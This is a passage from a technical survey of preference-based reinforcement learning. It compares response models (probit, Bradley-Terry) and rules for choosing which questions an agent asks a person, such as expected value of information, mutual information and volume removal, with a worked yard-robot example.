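The threshold is about 1.64σ, the value t for which Φ(t/σ) = 0.95. For a pair of policies that reaches it, the person would pick correctly at least 95% of the time if one of the two were the target and always produced the same run. In the yard, the robot would ask about A and any other plan, since their distance is 2, but not about B and C, whose distance is 1. Once it had ruled out A, no pair would reach the threshold, and it would have to fall back on step 4.

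Expected Belief Change is more selective. The agent generates a whole set of candidate queries, again from pairs of policies drawn from the posterior, and estimates how far each would move its belief. It doesn't know the answer in advance, so it averages over both possible answers, weighted by how likely it thinks they are:

$$H=\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}P(y\mid D)\int\big|P(\theta\mid D)-P(\theta\mid D,y)\big|\,d\theta$$

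It then asks the query with the largest H. To avoid running the sampler again for every candidate and answer, it reweights the policies it has already drawn. With two possible answers, the formula reduces to

$$H=2\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big|p(\theta)-\bar p\big|,$$

where p(θ) is the probability of one answer if θ is the target and p̄ is the average of p(θ) under the current belief. A query scores well when plausible targets predict different answers. At the start of the yard example, comparing A with B scores 0.65 and comparing B with C scores 0.34. The first is better because the second tells the robot nothing about A or D.

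The rule is myopic, since it looks only one answer ahead. Zhang and colleagues later compared their own query-selection method with both rules.

### Results on four control tasks

Wilson and colleagues tested their method on four standard control problems. An acrobot, a two-link robot that swings from a bar, has to reach a handstand. An underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. A cart has to keep a pole upright, and a bicycle has to stay balanced for 30,000 steps. For each task, they designed a near-optimal target policy by hand and wrote a program to simulate the expert. The program compared runs with the target's and made random errors according to the probit model. They withheld the rewards from the learner and used them only to score its policies.

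| Task | Policy parameters | Steps per run | Benefit of choosing queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 12 | 10 | Small |
| Mountain car | 16 | 10 | Large |
| Cart-pole | 12 | 10 or 20 | Large |
| Bicycle | 100 | 300 | Small |

The paper gives two different run lengths for cart-pole, and describes the curves as averages over 20 repetitions of learning in one place and 50 in another.

The method learned the target behaviour in every task, even with random queries, but the number of queries it needed differed greatly. In mountain car, it needed more than 500 random queries to match 50 chosen by Expected Belief Change. Many different policies in mountain car and cart-pole behave almost identically, so random pairs often looked alike and later queries tended to repeat earlier ones.

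In Acrobot, 25 random queries were enough to find the target, which left little to improve. Wilson and colleagues attribute the similar results in the bicycle task to the long runs and the choice of start states. From most positions the bicycle falls whatever the rider does, which makes policies hard to tell apart, so they started every run close to balance. Poor policies then stood out quickly, and good ones were not rare. Long runs also make answers more reliable under this response model, because distances add up over the steps. With σ fixed at 1, as in the experiments, a gap of 0.01 per step adds up to about 3 over 300 steps, and the expert picks the closer run 99.9% of the time. That falls to 54% over 10 steps, where the total gap is only 0.1.

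Expected Belief Change did slightly better than Query by Disagreement in every task except the bicycle task, but took about ten times as long to compute. The extra computation is worthwhile when a person's time is valuable and the agent can do it between questions.

The comparison with random queries overstates how much the selection rules contribute, because the random method drew its policies from the prior, while both active methods drew theirs from the posterior, which improves with each answer. A third baseline that drew policies from the posterior without further selection would have separated the two effects. Wilson and colleagues also argue that short runs are easy for people to judge, but no people took part in the experiments. The simulated expert used exactly the distance and noise that the learner assumed, so the results show that the inference works when the response model is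 right.

### Putting the belief on the reward

Methods that learn a reward function from comparisons usually assume that the person prefers the run with the higher total reward, and errs more often when the totals are close. The standard response model is

$$P(\xi_i\succ\xi_j\mid r)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_i)}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_i)}+e^{\beta r(\xi_j)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(r(\xi_i)-r(\xi_j))}},$$

where r(ξ) is the total reward along ξ and β expresses how reliable she is. This is the Boltzmann model from Bayesian IRL with only two options. Statisticians know it as the Bradley-Terry model, after Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. Zermelo had already used it in 1928 to rate chess players, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*.

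One justification for the Bradley-Terry model is that the odds multiply. If a person prefers B to C with odds of 2 to 1, and C to D with odds of 3 to 1, then under the model she prefers B to D with odds of 6 to 1. Another justification is that she forms a noisy impression of each option and picks the one that seems better. This gives the Bradley-Terry model if the noise comes from an extreme-value distribution, and the probit model if it is Gaussian.

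Hamilton and colleagues report that the probit and Bradley-Terry models usually fit data about equally well. After rescaling, their curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere, but the probit model assigns much lower probabilities to blatant mistakes. If one run is better by four standard deviations of the noise, the probability of a wrong answer is about 0.00003 under the probit model and 0.001 under the rescaled Bradley-Terry model. One careless click on an easy question therefore distorts the belief much more under the probit model.

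Either curve can be combined with either kind of belief. The survey by Wirth et al. lists both probit and logistic response models among methods that learn a utility function, a score for behaviour that serves as a reward. Under either curve, adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons reveal only differences in score. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) therefore requires the scores to sum to zero.

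### Planning again when conditions change

Wilson and colleagues' agent learns a policy but not a reward function. If the bicycle gets heavier or an obstacle blocks the usual route, the target policy may stop working, and the agent has no objective it could use to find a better one. It can only ask the person for new comparisons under the new conditions.

Suppose instead that the robot in the yard uses the Bradley-Terry model with its four reward candidates and β = 0.5. When the owner picks B over A, the probability of r₁ falls to 0.002, that of r₂ rises to 0.350 and those of r₃ and r₄ rise to 0.324 each. Plan B is now worth 0.70 on average, slightly more than C or D, so the robot would follow it. Then someone opens a gate, and the robot can serve the first and second spots in one trip without touching the bed. This plan is worth 2 under r₂ and r₃ and nothing under the others, or 1.35 on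 average, so the robot switches to it without asking anything. If the robot had only a belief over the four original plans, it could not assign a value to the fifth. It could measure how much the new plan resembles the old ones, but it could not tell from the resemblance that serving both spots is better than serving one.

In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019), the agent keeps separate beliefs about the reward of each state and action and about the dynamics. In each round, it twice samples a reward function and a dynamics model from these beliefs and plans a policy for them. It runs both policies and asks which run the person prefers. This resembles Query by Disagreement, except that the agent obtains each policy by planning. If the dynamics turn out to differ from what it believed, it can update that belief and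 keep what it knows about the reward. Novoseller and colleagues proved that the reward lost per step while learning becomes negligible in the long run, but their proof assumes that the probability of a preference increases linearly with the reward difference. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) also samples rewards and dynamics together and computes two policies from the samples.

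The agent doesn't need a model of the dynamics to learn a reward this way. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, put a Gaussian prior on reward weights and improve the policy directly from observed transitions. With n answers, the likelihood of each is

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta>0]+\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-m\Delta}},$$

where Δ is the preferred run's total reward minus the other's, and m sets the steepness of the curve. The first term rewards agreement with the person's answer and the second gives a little extra for a wide margin. Wirth and colleagues chose the proportions so that agreeing with one more answer always outweighs widening the margins on the rest. They use either the most probable sampled weights or the posterior mean, which amounts to planning for the mean reward.

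A reward function also lets the agent ask about situations it has not yet faced. *CRED* (2026) designs the environments for its comparisons, then optimises new trajectories for the learned reward.

### The case for learning a policy directly

A reward function has to explain the person's answers as a sum of rewards for individual steps. Wirth et al. note in their survey that this fails if her judgment depends on something the agent's description of the state leaves out. For example, she may dislike a second trip past her window because she remembers the first. A model that compares whole runs with a target policy doesn't need to divide her judgment among the steps.

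People may also judge short segments partly by how well the agent acted, not only by the reward it collected. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that a model based on regret, or how far a segment falls short of optimal behaviour, described people's choices better than total reward did. This is closer to Wilson and colleagues' assumption, since both compare the segment with a standard of good behaviour. But regret measures the shortfall in reward, so a segment can differ greatly from the target and still have no regret. The distance model penalises any departure from the target, even one that does the job better.

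*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) returned to scoring a policy by its closeness to the preferred segment. It argues that a learned reward may not match the true one, whereas the person's answers are explicit labels the agent can learn from directly. The method measures the distance from the policy to each recorded step, so it doesn't need to simulate a target policy for every comparison.

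The usual objection to learning a policy directly is that it takes too many answers. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the approach potentially very sample-inefficient, and Novoseller and colleagues write that it needs either more samples or an expert to design the policy's parameters. Wirth et al.'s survey says direct policy search typically works for fewer than a hundred parameters, and the bicycle policy already had a hundred. Learning the policy is reasonable for a small controller that will keep working under the same conditions, but a reward function is more useful for an agent that must plan across changing conditions.

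### APRIL and whole-run comparisons

In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) ask the person to judge complete runs. They had swarm robotics in mind, where an expert can see whether a group of robots behaves well but can't say what each robot should do. In each round, the agent shows one new run, and the expert says whether it is better than the best run so far.

APRIL clusters the agent's sensor and motor readings into typical situations and describes a run by u, the fraction of time the agent spends in each. The run's utility is the weighted sum w·u. The weights w are something between a policy and a reward function. The agent can use them to score runs it has never demonstrated, but they are not rewards for individual steps, because u records fractions of a whole run.

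To choose the next run, APRIL considers all the weights consistent with the expert's answers. Some of them rank a candidate run u above the current best run u\*, and the others don't. The expert will keep whichever run she prefers, so the value of showing u is

$$\mathrm{EUS}(u)=\mathbb{E}_w\big[\max(w\cdot u,\;w\cdot u^*)\big],$$

the expected utility of selection (EUS). This rule looks for a run that might turn out to be very good, while Expected Belief Change looks for an informative answer whether or not either run is any good.

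Computing the average exactly is impractical with many weights, so Akrour and colleagues fit two weight vectors with a support vector machine, a method that separates examples by the widest possible margin. One fit assumes that the expert will prefer the new run, and the other assumes that she won't. The quality of each fit gives a rough estimate of how likely that answer is. In artificial problems with 10 to 100 dimensions, this shortcut came close to an estimate from 10,000 sampled weight vectors, though it got worse as the dimension rose. It also lacks the approximate optimality guarantees of the exact criterion.

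Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on mountain car and on a simulated cancer treatment, in which the policy sets a drug dose each month to keep both tumour size and toxicity low. Programs again served as the expert. In both tasks, APRIL matched an IRL method after about 15 rankings. The IRL method took 7 rounds to find an optimal policy in mountain car and 2 in the cancer task, but it started with an expert demonstration, which APRIL did not have.

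APRIL's 15 rankings are fewer than the 50 queries that Wilson and colleagues used in mountain car, but each ranking requires more work from the expert. Fifty pairs of 10-step runs total 1,000 steps, and a single APRIL run could last that long. The two papers also used different policies and different simulated experts, so the counts do not establish which method learns faster. Akrour and colleagues also recognised that an expert judging a whole run may like or dislike only part of it, and that the agent cannot learn from a single answer which part.

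## Working out what a question is worth

Wilson and colleagues' Expected Belief Change scores a question by how far the answer would move the agent's belief. But a large change in belief does not always lead to a better decision. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, gives the example of a web assistant that recommends homes in Boston. The assistant may have no idea how its user feels about high altitudes, but altitude hardly matters when every home is in Boston, so asking about it would waste her time. The agent can instead score a question by how much the answer would improve its actions.

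### The value of an answer

This idea comes from decision analysis. Cohn quotes Ronald Howard, who was writing about "information value theory" in 1966. Suppose the agent may ask one question, q, before it commits to a policy. For each possible answer o, it can work out the belief it would then hold and the mean reward under that belief, r̄ₒ, and plan for that mean reward. The question's expected posterior utility (EPU) is the value the agent would then get on average:

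$$\mathrm{EPU}(q)=\sum_o P(o\mid q)\,\max_\pi V^\pi_{\bar r_o}$$

The expected value of information (EVOI) is the improvement over acting without an answer:

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q)=\mathrm{EPU}(q)-\max_\pi V^\pi_{\bar r}$$

Suppose the robot in the yard can ask the owner "A or B?", and she always names the plan that is worth more to her. She says A only under r₁, so the robot expects that answer with probability 1/4. It then knows the true reward function and gets 10 from plan A. If she says B, then r₂, r₃ and r₄ remain equally likely, and each plan that goes round the bed has an expected value of 2/3. The EPU is 10/4 + (3/4)(2/3) = 3.0. Without asking, the robot expects 0.5, so the EVOI is 2.5. Learning the true reward function outright would have an EVOI of 3.5.

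The robot can still choose C or D after she says B, whereas APRIL's expected utility of selection assumes the agent follows the option the person picks. EVOI is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer and keep its old policy. But EVOI is the agent's own estimate, and it relies on the response model being right.

### Expected Myopic Gain

Cohn and colleagues used this idea in a method for choosing questions, Expected Myopic Gain (EMG). The agent calculates the gain from each possible answer and averages over the answers. If π₀ is the best policy before the question and πₒ the best policy after answer o, the gain is

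$$\mathrm{Gain}(q,o)=V^{\pi_o}_{\bar r_o}-V^{\pi_0}_{\bar r_o}.$$

The formula values both policies under the new belief, because subtracting what the agent expected to get before it asked would count bad news as a loss. Suppose the robot has seen the owner cut across the yard, so r₁ has probability 0.7 and plan A is worth 5.8. It asks "A or B?" and she says B. The best plan is now worth only 0.67, about 5.1 less than the robot expected before. But without the answer the robot would have followed plan A, which is worth −4 under the new belief, so the gain is 0.67 − (−4) = 4.67.

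The gain from an answer can't be negative, because πₒ is the best policy under the new belief and π₀ can't do better. Averaged over the answers, the two calculations give the same value, 1.4 in this example, because the possible new beliefs average out to the old one.

Cohn and colleagues show that EMG chooses the best possible question under two conditions. The agent can ask exactly one question in its current state, and after the answer it commits to a policy that it never changes. They tested the method in two small domains. In the tree, the agent takes two actions and ends in one of four final states. In the grid, it crosses nine squares to reach a goal. It could ask either about the reward in a state or about the transition probabilities of an action, and it knew everything else. Cohn and colleagues sampled 10,000 problems from the agent's prior, repeated this ten times, and measured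 how much each answer improved the policy:

| Question about | Domain | Random | EMG | Best fixed | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | Tree | 0.0137 | 0.0202 | 0.0203 | 0.0473 |
| Transitions | Grid | 0.382 | 0.715 | 0.740 | 3.12 |
| Rewards | Tree | 0.0530 | 0.0576 | 0.0586 | 0.127 |
| Rewards | Grid | 0.851 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 4.04 |

"Best fixed" is the single question that was best on average over the sampled problems. "Omniscient" is the best question for each problem separately, which the agent could find only if it already knew the answers. No real method can use this hindsight, so the omniscient column does not show how much EMG could improve.

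For rewards on the grid, EMG asks about one of two squares. The agent must pass through at least one of them on its way to the goal and can choose which, so it can act on the answer. The two squares are equally good to ask about, and Cohn and colleagues attribute EMG's shortfall against the best fixed question to luck in breaking such ties. The agent also estimates gains from a few hundred samples, which may slightly reduce its performance.

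To relax the second condition, they gave the agent unexpected answers to one or two random questions after it had asked its own. EMG's choice stayed close to the best. With one extra answer about rewards on the grid, it scored 1.82, compared with 1.84 for the best fixed question and 1.46 for a random one. But the extra answers made EMG's question less valuable than estimated. For transitions in the tree, the estimated gain was 0.0212, but the actual gain was 0.0164 with one extra answer and 0.0121 with two.

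### Counting bits instead of value

To compute a question's EVOI, the agent has to solve a planning problem for every possible answer. Many researchers avoid this by measuring how much the answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities and 2 bits for four. The expected reduction in the entropy of the belief is the mutual information between the answer and the reward function:

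$$I(q)=H(o)-\mathbb{E}_r\big[H(o\mid r)\big]$$

H(o) measures how unsure the agent is about what the person will say, and the other term measures how unsure the person herself would be about her answer. If she never makes mistakes, that second term is zero.

The question "A or B?" carries 0.81 bits, less than the 1-bit maximum for a two-way question, because the robot already expects her to say B. Suppose the robot could instead ask whether the true reward function is in {r₁, r₂} or {r₃, r₄}. Both answers are equally likely, so this question carries the full 1 bit, but its EVOI is only 1.5. If she answers {r₁, r₂}, the robot's best choice is to cross the bed, which is worth 10 or −4 with equal probability, or 3 on average. If she answers {r₃, r₄}, plans C and D are worth 1 each. The EPU is the average of these values, 2.0, compared with 3.0 for "A or B?".

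The more informative question is less useful because entropy doesn't measure how much reward a mistake loses. Treating r₁ as r₂ loses the robot 10 units of reward, while treating r₃ as r₄ loses it only 2. An agent that always tries to halve the remaining candidates has the same problem. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) applies a form of this halving strategy to requests for demonstrations.

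Mistakes by the person reduce both measures. If she answers "A or B?" correctly only 90% of the time, she says A with probability 0.3. Plan A is worth 6.5 after she says A, and the best plan is worth 0.64 after she says B. The EPU falls to 2.4 and the EVOI to 1.9, and the information falls to 0.41 bits.

### Volume removal and near-identical options

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) chooses the comparison expected to remove the most volume from the space of possible reward functions. The volume removed is the total probability lost when the agent multiplies its belief by the likelihood of the answer, before rescaling. If the agent expects one of two answers with probability p, the expected volume removed is 2p(1 − p). In a simulated driving task, the method converged on the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose questions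 actively or used questions they had not generated themselves.

This score is highest when p is 0.5, whatever the reason for the uncertainty. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that a question with identical options therefore gets the highest possible score, although the answer to it reveals nothing. The yard example shows how far apart the three measures can be:

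| Question | Volume removed | Bits | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A or B?", answers always right | 0.38 | 0.81 | 2.5 |
| "A or B?", answers right 90% of the time | 0.42 | 0.41 | 1.9 |
| {r₁, r₂} or {r₃, r₄}?, answers always right | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| "A or A?" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Mistakes actually raise the volume-removal score of "A or B?", because they make the answer harder to predict.

Volume removal can also favour questions whose options are nearly identical. In Bıyık and colleagues' example, a robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and it treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Volume removal leads it to ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which she can't tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues say the method has worked in practice only because its optimiser tends to settle on a local optimum instead of the useless question that scores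 highest.

They recommend mutual information, which takes about as much computation and gives identical options a score of zero. It favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested both criteria on simulated users and on people, including with a physical Fetch robot. The simulated users gave fewer wrong answers to the mutual-information questions, especially early on, which helped the robot learn faster. In the studies with people, each participant answered 15 questions of each type in random order, without knowing which criterion had produced which. The robot again learned significantly faster from the mutual-information questions. Both criteria measure information, so we can't tell from these experiments whether EVOI would have done better.

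### Asking for a demonstration

An agent can also ask what the person would do in a particular state. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a way to choose that state. They point out that an agent can be very unsure of the reward and still know what the person would do. If a state offers only one action, for instance, every reward function predicts the same answer. They therefore look at uncertainty about her actions:

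1. Sample reward functions from the posterior and compute a policy for each.
2. For every action in a state, collect the probabilities that these policies give it and sort them into K equal bins.
3. Compute the entropy of the distribution over bins and average it over the actions.
4. Ask about the state with the highest average.

This method, later known as active sampling, ignores whether the agent will ever reach the state and how much reward a wrong action would lose there. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* raises another objection. In the first state of its example, one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1, so the agent already knows which is better. In the second state, either action could be better. The entropy of the action probabilities is 1.0 bit in the first state and 0.86 bits in the second, so the agent asks about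 the wrong one. The example computes this entropy from exact probabilities, without bins. If the actions in the first state differ only in their immediate rewards, the person picks the better one with probability 0.9997 if it is worth 5 and 0.99999 if it is worth 7. Both probabilities fall into the same bin unless K is about 3,000 or more, so the objection hardly applies to the method with bins.

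This problem is more serious for a later method by Kweon, Hwang and Park, which requests whole trajectories and adds up the entropy of the predicted actions along the way. When all actions in a state are equally good, the person chooses at random, and the entropy stays high however much the agent learns. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning* tested the method in a grid with a "jail" that no action can leave. The agent using it kept asking for demonstrations from the jail and learned nothing useful. Two methods based on information gain led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

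Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011), in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, compared active sampling with EMG directly. One test used Puddle World, a grid of 441 squares with two sources of good or bad reward and 2,500 reward candidates. The agent asked five questions, and a program answered with the best action. EMG was always best for a single question, as the theory predicts. Over several questions, the result depended on the discount factor:

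| Discount factor | Result after several questions |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | EMG better throughout; active sampling about as good as random |
| 0.9 | EMG better for questions two to four |
| 0.99 | Active sampling better for questions four and five |
| 0.999 | EMG better again |

With a low discount factor, EMG mostly queried squares near the start, where the agent would collect most of its discounted reward. At 0.999, the reward from staying near the goal outweighed any losses on the way, so EMG mainly queried the goal region. Active sampling favored neither region, which helped only at 0.99, when both mattered.

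Their other test was a driving task with 1,000 reward candidates and too many states to check them all, so the agent had to choose from a random sample of questions. Active sampling evaluated each question in about 1/200 of the time EMG took. It found a better question when the agent had very little time, but EMG did better once the agent had at least three seconds. Cohn and colleagues then combined the two by having the agent rank 16 random questions with active sampling and spend the rest of its time computing EMG for the highest-ranked ones. For a single question, this hybrid matched or beat both methods at every time limit, so active sampling can be useful for narrowing down the questions even when it is a poor way to make the final choice.

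A question's worth also depends on how much effort it takes to answer. *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, by Cui and Niekum, describes an agent that shows a person a trajectory and has her divide it into good and bad stretches. The agent chooses the trajectory by predicting how she would label each candidate and picking the one it expects to change its belief over rewards the most. In 64-state grids, a trajectory of eight steps needed only about two dividing points. Active sampling, which requested eight separate demonstrations each round, did better at first, but the critiques nearly caught up by round 12. When each dividing point was counted as the same effort as a demonstration, the critiques did better. A program supplied all the answers, so the experiment did not test whether people find the two tasks equally hard.

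### Aiming information at the policy

Mutual information doesn't have to be about the whole reward function. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a robot that collects food for a person and has time for only four moves. It doesn't know how much she likes cherries, pears, apples or corn. Two routes might be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn to choose between them.

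Lindner and colleagues' method, IDRL, samples reward functions from the belief and plans a policy for each. It selects the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, and asks the question that should reveal most about that difference. They model the reward with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions under which any weighted sum of rewards is Gaussian. When answers are noisy weighted sums of rewards, the most informative question is therefore the one that leaves the least variance in that difference.

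In the yard, the difference in value between A and B has a variance of 41. Asking "A or B?" would reduce this to 0.67 on average, while asking about the two pairs would reduce it only to 32. But the question about pairs would give more information about the difference, 1 bit compared with 0.81, because entropy, unlike variance, ignores how far apart the possible differences are. So a question can give the most information about the right policies without being the most useful.

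Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL on simulated robots that had to move down a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings of short clips, they measured the learned policy's regret against one trained on the true reward:

| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions to learn about the whole reward function did no better than choosing them at random, because the agent asked about parts of the corridor that its policy did not yet reach. But IDRL took about 40 hours to run, compared with two or three for the other methods. On a simpler driving task, IDRL had only a small advantage over ordinary information gain. On standard robot-control tasks with a neural-network reward model, IDRL learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few tasks. Programs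 answered the questions in all of these experiments.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning* applies a similar idea to demonstrations. The goal is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) policy, one whose value is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. For each state and action, the agent considers how much better that action might be than the one it plans to take. It classes this difference as zero, small or too large, and requests the demonstration it expects to give the most information about which class is correct. This criterion is called PAC-EIG, and the version based on information about the reward itself is called Reward-EIG.

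The paper proves an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations PAC-EIG needs to reach the PAC target, even if the expert makes Boltzmann-style mistakes. The bound is far too loose for planning an experiment, since it is about 1.5 trillion for 100 states, four actions, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1. In a 100-state grid with two possible starting points, a variant of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the agent expects to visit it reached the target by step 50. The weighting made the difference, because plain PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG. The criterion from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which chooses questions about starting states where the current policy might do very badly, also did worse than the weighted variant. In a smaller grid where the agent could start anywhere, all these methods performed about equally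 well. Almost every state mattered there, so learning the reward and improving the policy required much the same questions.

### More questions, or a different task

EVOI's advantage in the yard depends on the robot having only one question. If it has two and starts with "A or B?", there is a 3/4 chance that three candidates remain, and another two-way question can't separate them all. With this start, it can achieve at most 3.5 on average. If it instead asks whether the reward function is in {r₁, r₂} or {r₃, r₄}, and then whether it is in {r₁, r₃} or {r₂, r₄}, it identifies the function and gets 4.0. Each of these questions has an EVOI of 1.5 by itself, but the one asked second adds 2.0. A myopic agent doesn't account for this, because it values every question as if it were the last.

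By contrast, each new answer adds less information the more the agent already has. Bıyık and colleagues use this to show that an agent that picks the most informative question each time gets at least 90% as much information as the best sequence if it asks about 2.3 times as many questions. The guarantee covers only information, so the agent may still learn a great deal that never affects its policy. In Cohn and colleagues' Puddle World test, EMG usually stayed ahead over five questions even though it is myopic.

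A change in the task can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the robot asks its one question today, and tomorrow someone puts a fence around the flower bed, so that plan A is no longer possible. The answer to "A or B?" is now worthless, because the robot still gets only 0.5 on average from the remaining plans. If it had asked about the two pairs, it would get 1.0. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in IDRL. They designed it for a single environment, and the reward model it produces may not work well in others. They suggest choosing questions for a distribution of environments. If the designer can't say what that distribution is, it is safer to choose questions by how much they reveal about the reward itself. This is also the natural criterion when researchers want to learn the reward, as in studies of what motivates mice in a maze.

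## Finding the best question without checking every policy

If an agent can ask only one question, it should ask the one with the highest EVOI, but it cannot compute the EVOI of every question. Suppose a robot has three possible moves on each square of a 150-square grid. It then has about 4 × 10⁷¹ deterministic policies and about 7 × 10¹⁴² pairs of policies it could ask about. It could also ask whether the reward in some state exceeds 0.5, 0.51, or any other threshold, so the number of possible questions is infinite. Evaluating each question would also require a round of planning for every possible answer.

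Zhang and colleagues construct a good question directly. They apply two earlier results about people choosing between options to policies in reward-uncertain MDPs.

### Why policies are enough

Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) prove in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* that an agent allowed one question with k possible answers loses nothing by only asking the person to choose among k decisions it could carry out. In a reward-uncertain MDP the decisions are policies, so the agent only needs to consider policy queries of the form "Which of these k policies is best for you?"

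The proof turns any question into a policy query that is at least as good:

1. Take any question q with k answers.
2. For each answer j, find the policy πⱼ that the agent would follow after hearing it.
3. Instead of q, ask the person which of π₁, …, πₖ is best for her.

If the agent asks q, a person with reward function r gives answer j with probability P(j | r), and the agent follows πⱼ. If it asks the policy query, it follows whichever of the same policies is worth most to her. An average can't exceed the largest value it includes, so

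$$\mathrm{EPU}(q)=\sum_r\psi(r)\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(j\mid r)\,V^{\pi_j}_r\;\le\;\sum_r\psi(r)\max_{j}V^{\pi_j}_r.$$

For example, asking the yard's owner whether her reward function is in {r₁, r₂} or {r₃, r₄} has an EPU of 2.0. The robot would follow plan A after the first answer and could follow plan C after the second. Asking "A or C?" instead raises the EPU to 3.0. The whole improvement comes from r₂, under which the robot would cross the bed and lose 4 after the original question, but would go round the bed after "A or C?"

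The agent can repeat the procedure on the new question until it stops helping. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, studied such choices for product recommendation. Their longer paper, *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* (2020), calls the repeated procedure query iteration and finds that it is fast and works well in practice, though with no guarantee. In the yard it can get stuck at "B or C?", which is worth only 1.0. If the owner picks at random when she has no preference, the best plan after either answer is the one she named, so the procedure returns the same question.

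### Replacing EPU with a simpler score

EPU is hard to maximise because the agent has to search all its policies again after each answer. The expected utility of selection (EUS), which APRIL also uses, avoids this by assuming that the agent simply follows the policy the person picks. Write P(π) for the probability that she picks π. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{EUS}(q)&=\sum_{\pi\in q}P(\pi)\sum_r P(r\mid\pi)\,V^\pi_r\\
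&=\sum_r\psi(r)\sum_{\pi\in q}P(\pi\mid r)\,V^\pi_r\\
&=\sum_r\psi(r)\max_{\pi\in q}V^\pi_r.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses Bayes' rule. The third assumes that the person makes no mistakes, so under each reward function she picks the policy with the highest value. EUS is therefore the value of the best policy in the query, averaged over the reward candidates. For "A or B?" in the yard, it is (10 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 3.0.

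The EUS of a particular query can be far below its EPU. Suppose the robot has seen the owner cut across the yard and gives r₁ a probability of 0.7. The EUS of "B or C?" is 0.4, but its EPU is at least 5.8, because the robot could ignore the answer and follow plan A.

Nevertheless, Viappiani and Boutilier prove that a query with the highest EUS also has the highest EPU. A query's EUS never exceeds its EPU, since an agent that is free to plan again can still follow the chosen policy. The construction above turns any question into a policy query whose EUS is at least the question's EPU. So if some question had a higher EPU than the highest EUS of any policy query, the construction would produce a query with an even higher EUS, which is impossible. With the best query, the agent can therefore follow the policy the person picked and doesn't need to plan again.

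Zhang and colleagues assume error-free answers and leave noisy ones to future work. Viappiani and Boutilier show that some kinds of noise do little harm if the agent knows how the person errs. If she picks each inferior option with the same small probability, the result still holds for queries with at most k options. If she follows the Boltzmann model with reliability β, mistakes reduce the EUS of a two-way query by at most about 0.28/β, because they are common only when the options are close in value and choosing the wrong one loses little. For "A or B?" with β = 0.5, EUS falls from 3.0 to 2.67, within the bound of 0.56. A query chosen as if she made no mistakes is therefore close to the best. The consequences differ if the agent's model of her mistakes is wrong.

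### Adding one policy at a time

The agent still has to find k policies with a high EUS. Viappiani and Boutilier build the set greedily, starting with the best option under the current belief and repeatedly adding the one that raises EUS the most. Applying this directly to an MDP would mean evaluating every policy for each addition. Zhang and colleagues keep the greedy procedure but find each new policy by solving an optimisation problem.

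Let mᵣ be the value under r of the best policy already in the query. A new policy π helps only under the candidates where it beats mᵣ, so the agent looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_r\psi(r)\max\big(V^\pi_r-m_r,\;0\big).$$

In the yard, plans B, C and D tie at 0.5, so suppose the robot starts with B. Each of the other plans helps under one candidate:

| Query | Best value under r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄ | EUS |
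|---|---|---|
| B | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| B and A | 10, 2, 0, 0 | 3.0 |
| B and C | 0, 2, 2, 0 | 1.0 |
| B and D | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 1.0 |

The robot adds A, although A has the worst average of the four plans. Offering the two plans with the highest averages would have left out A, the plan most worth asking about. If the robot is allowed to offer a third plan, it adds C or D, and EUS rises to 3.5.

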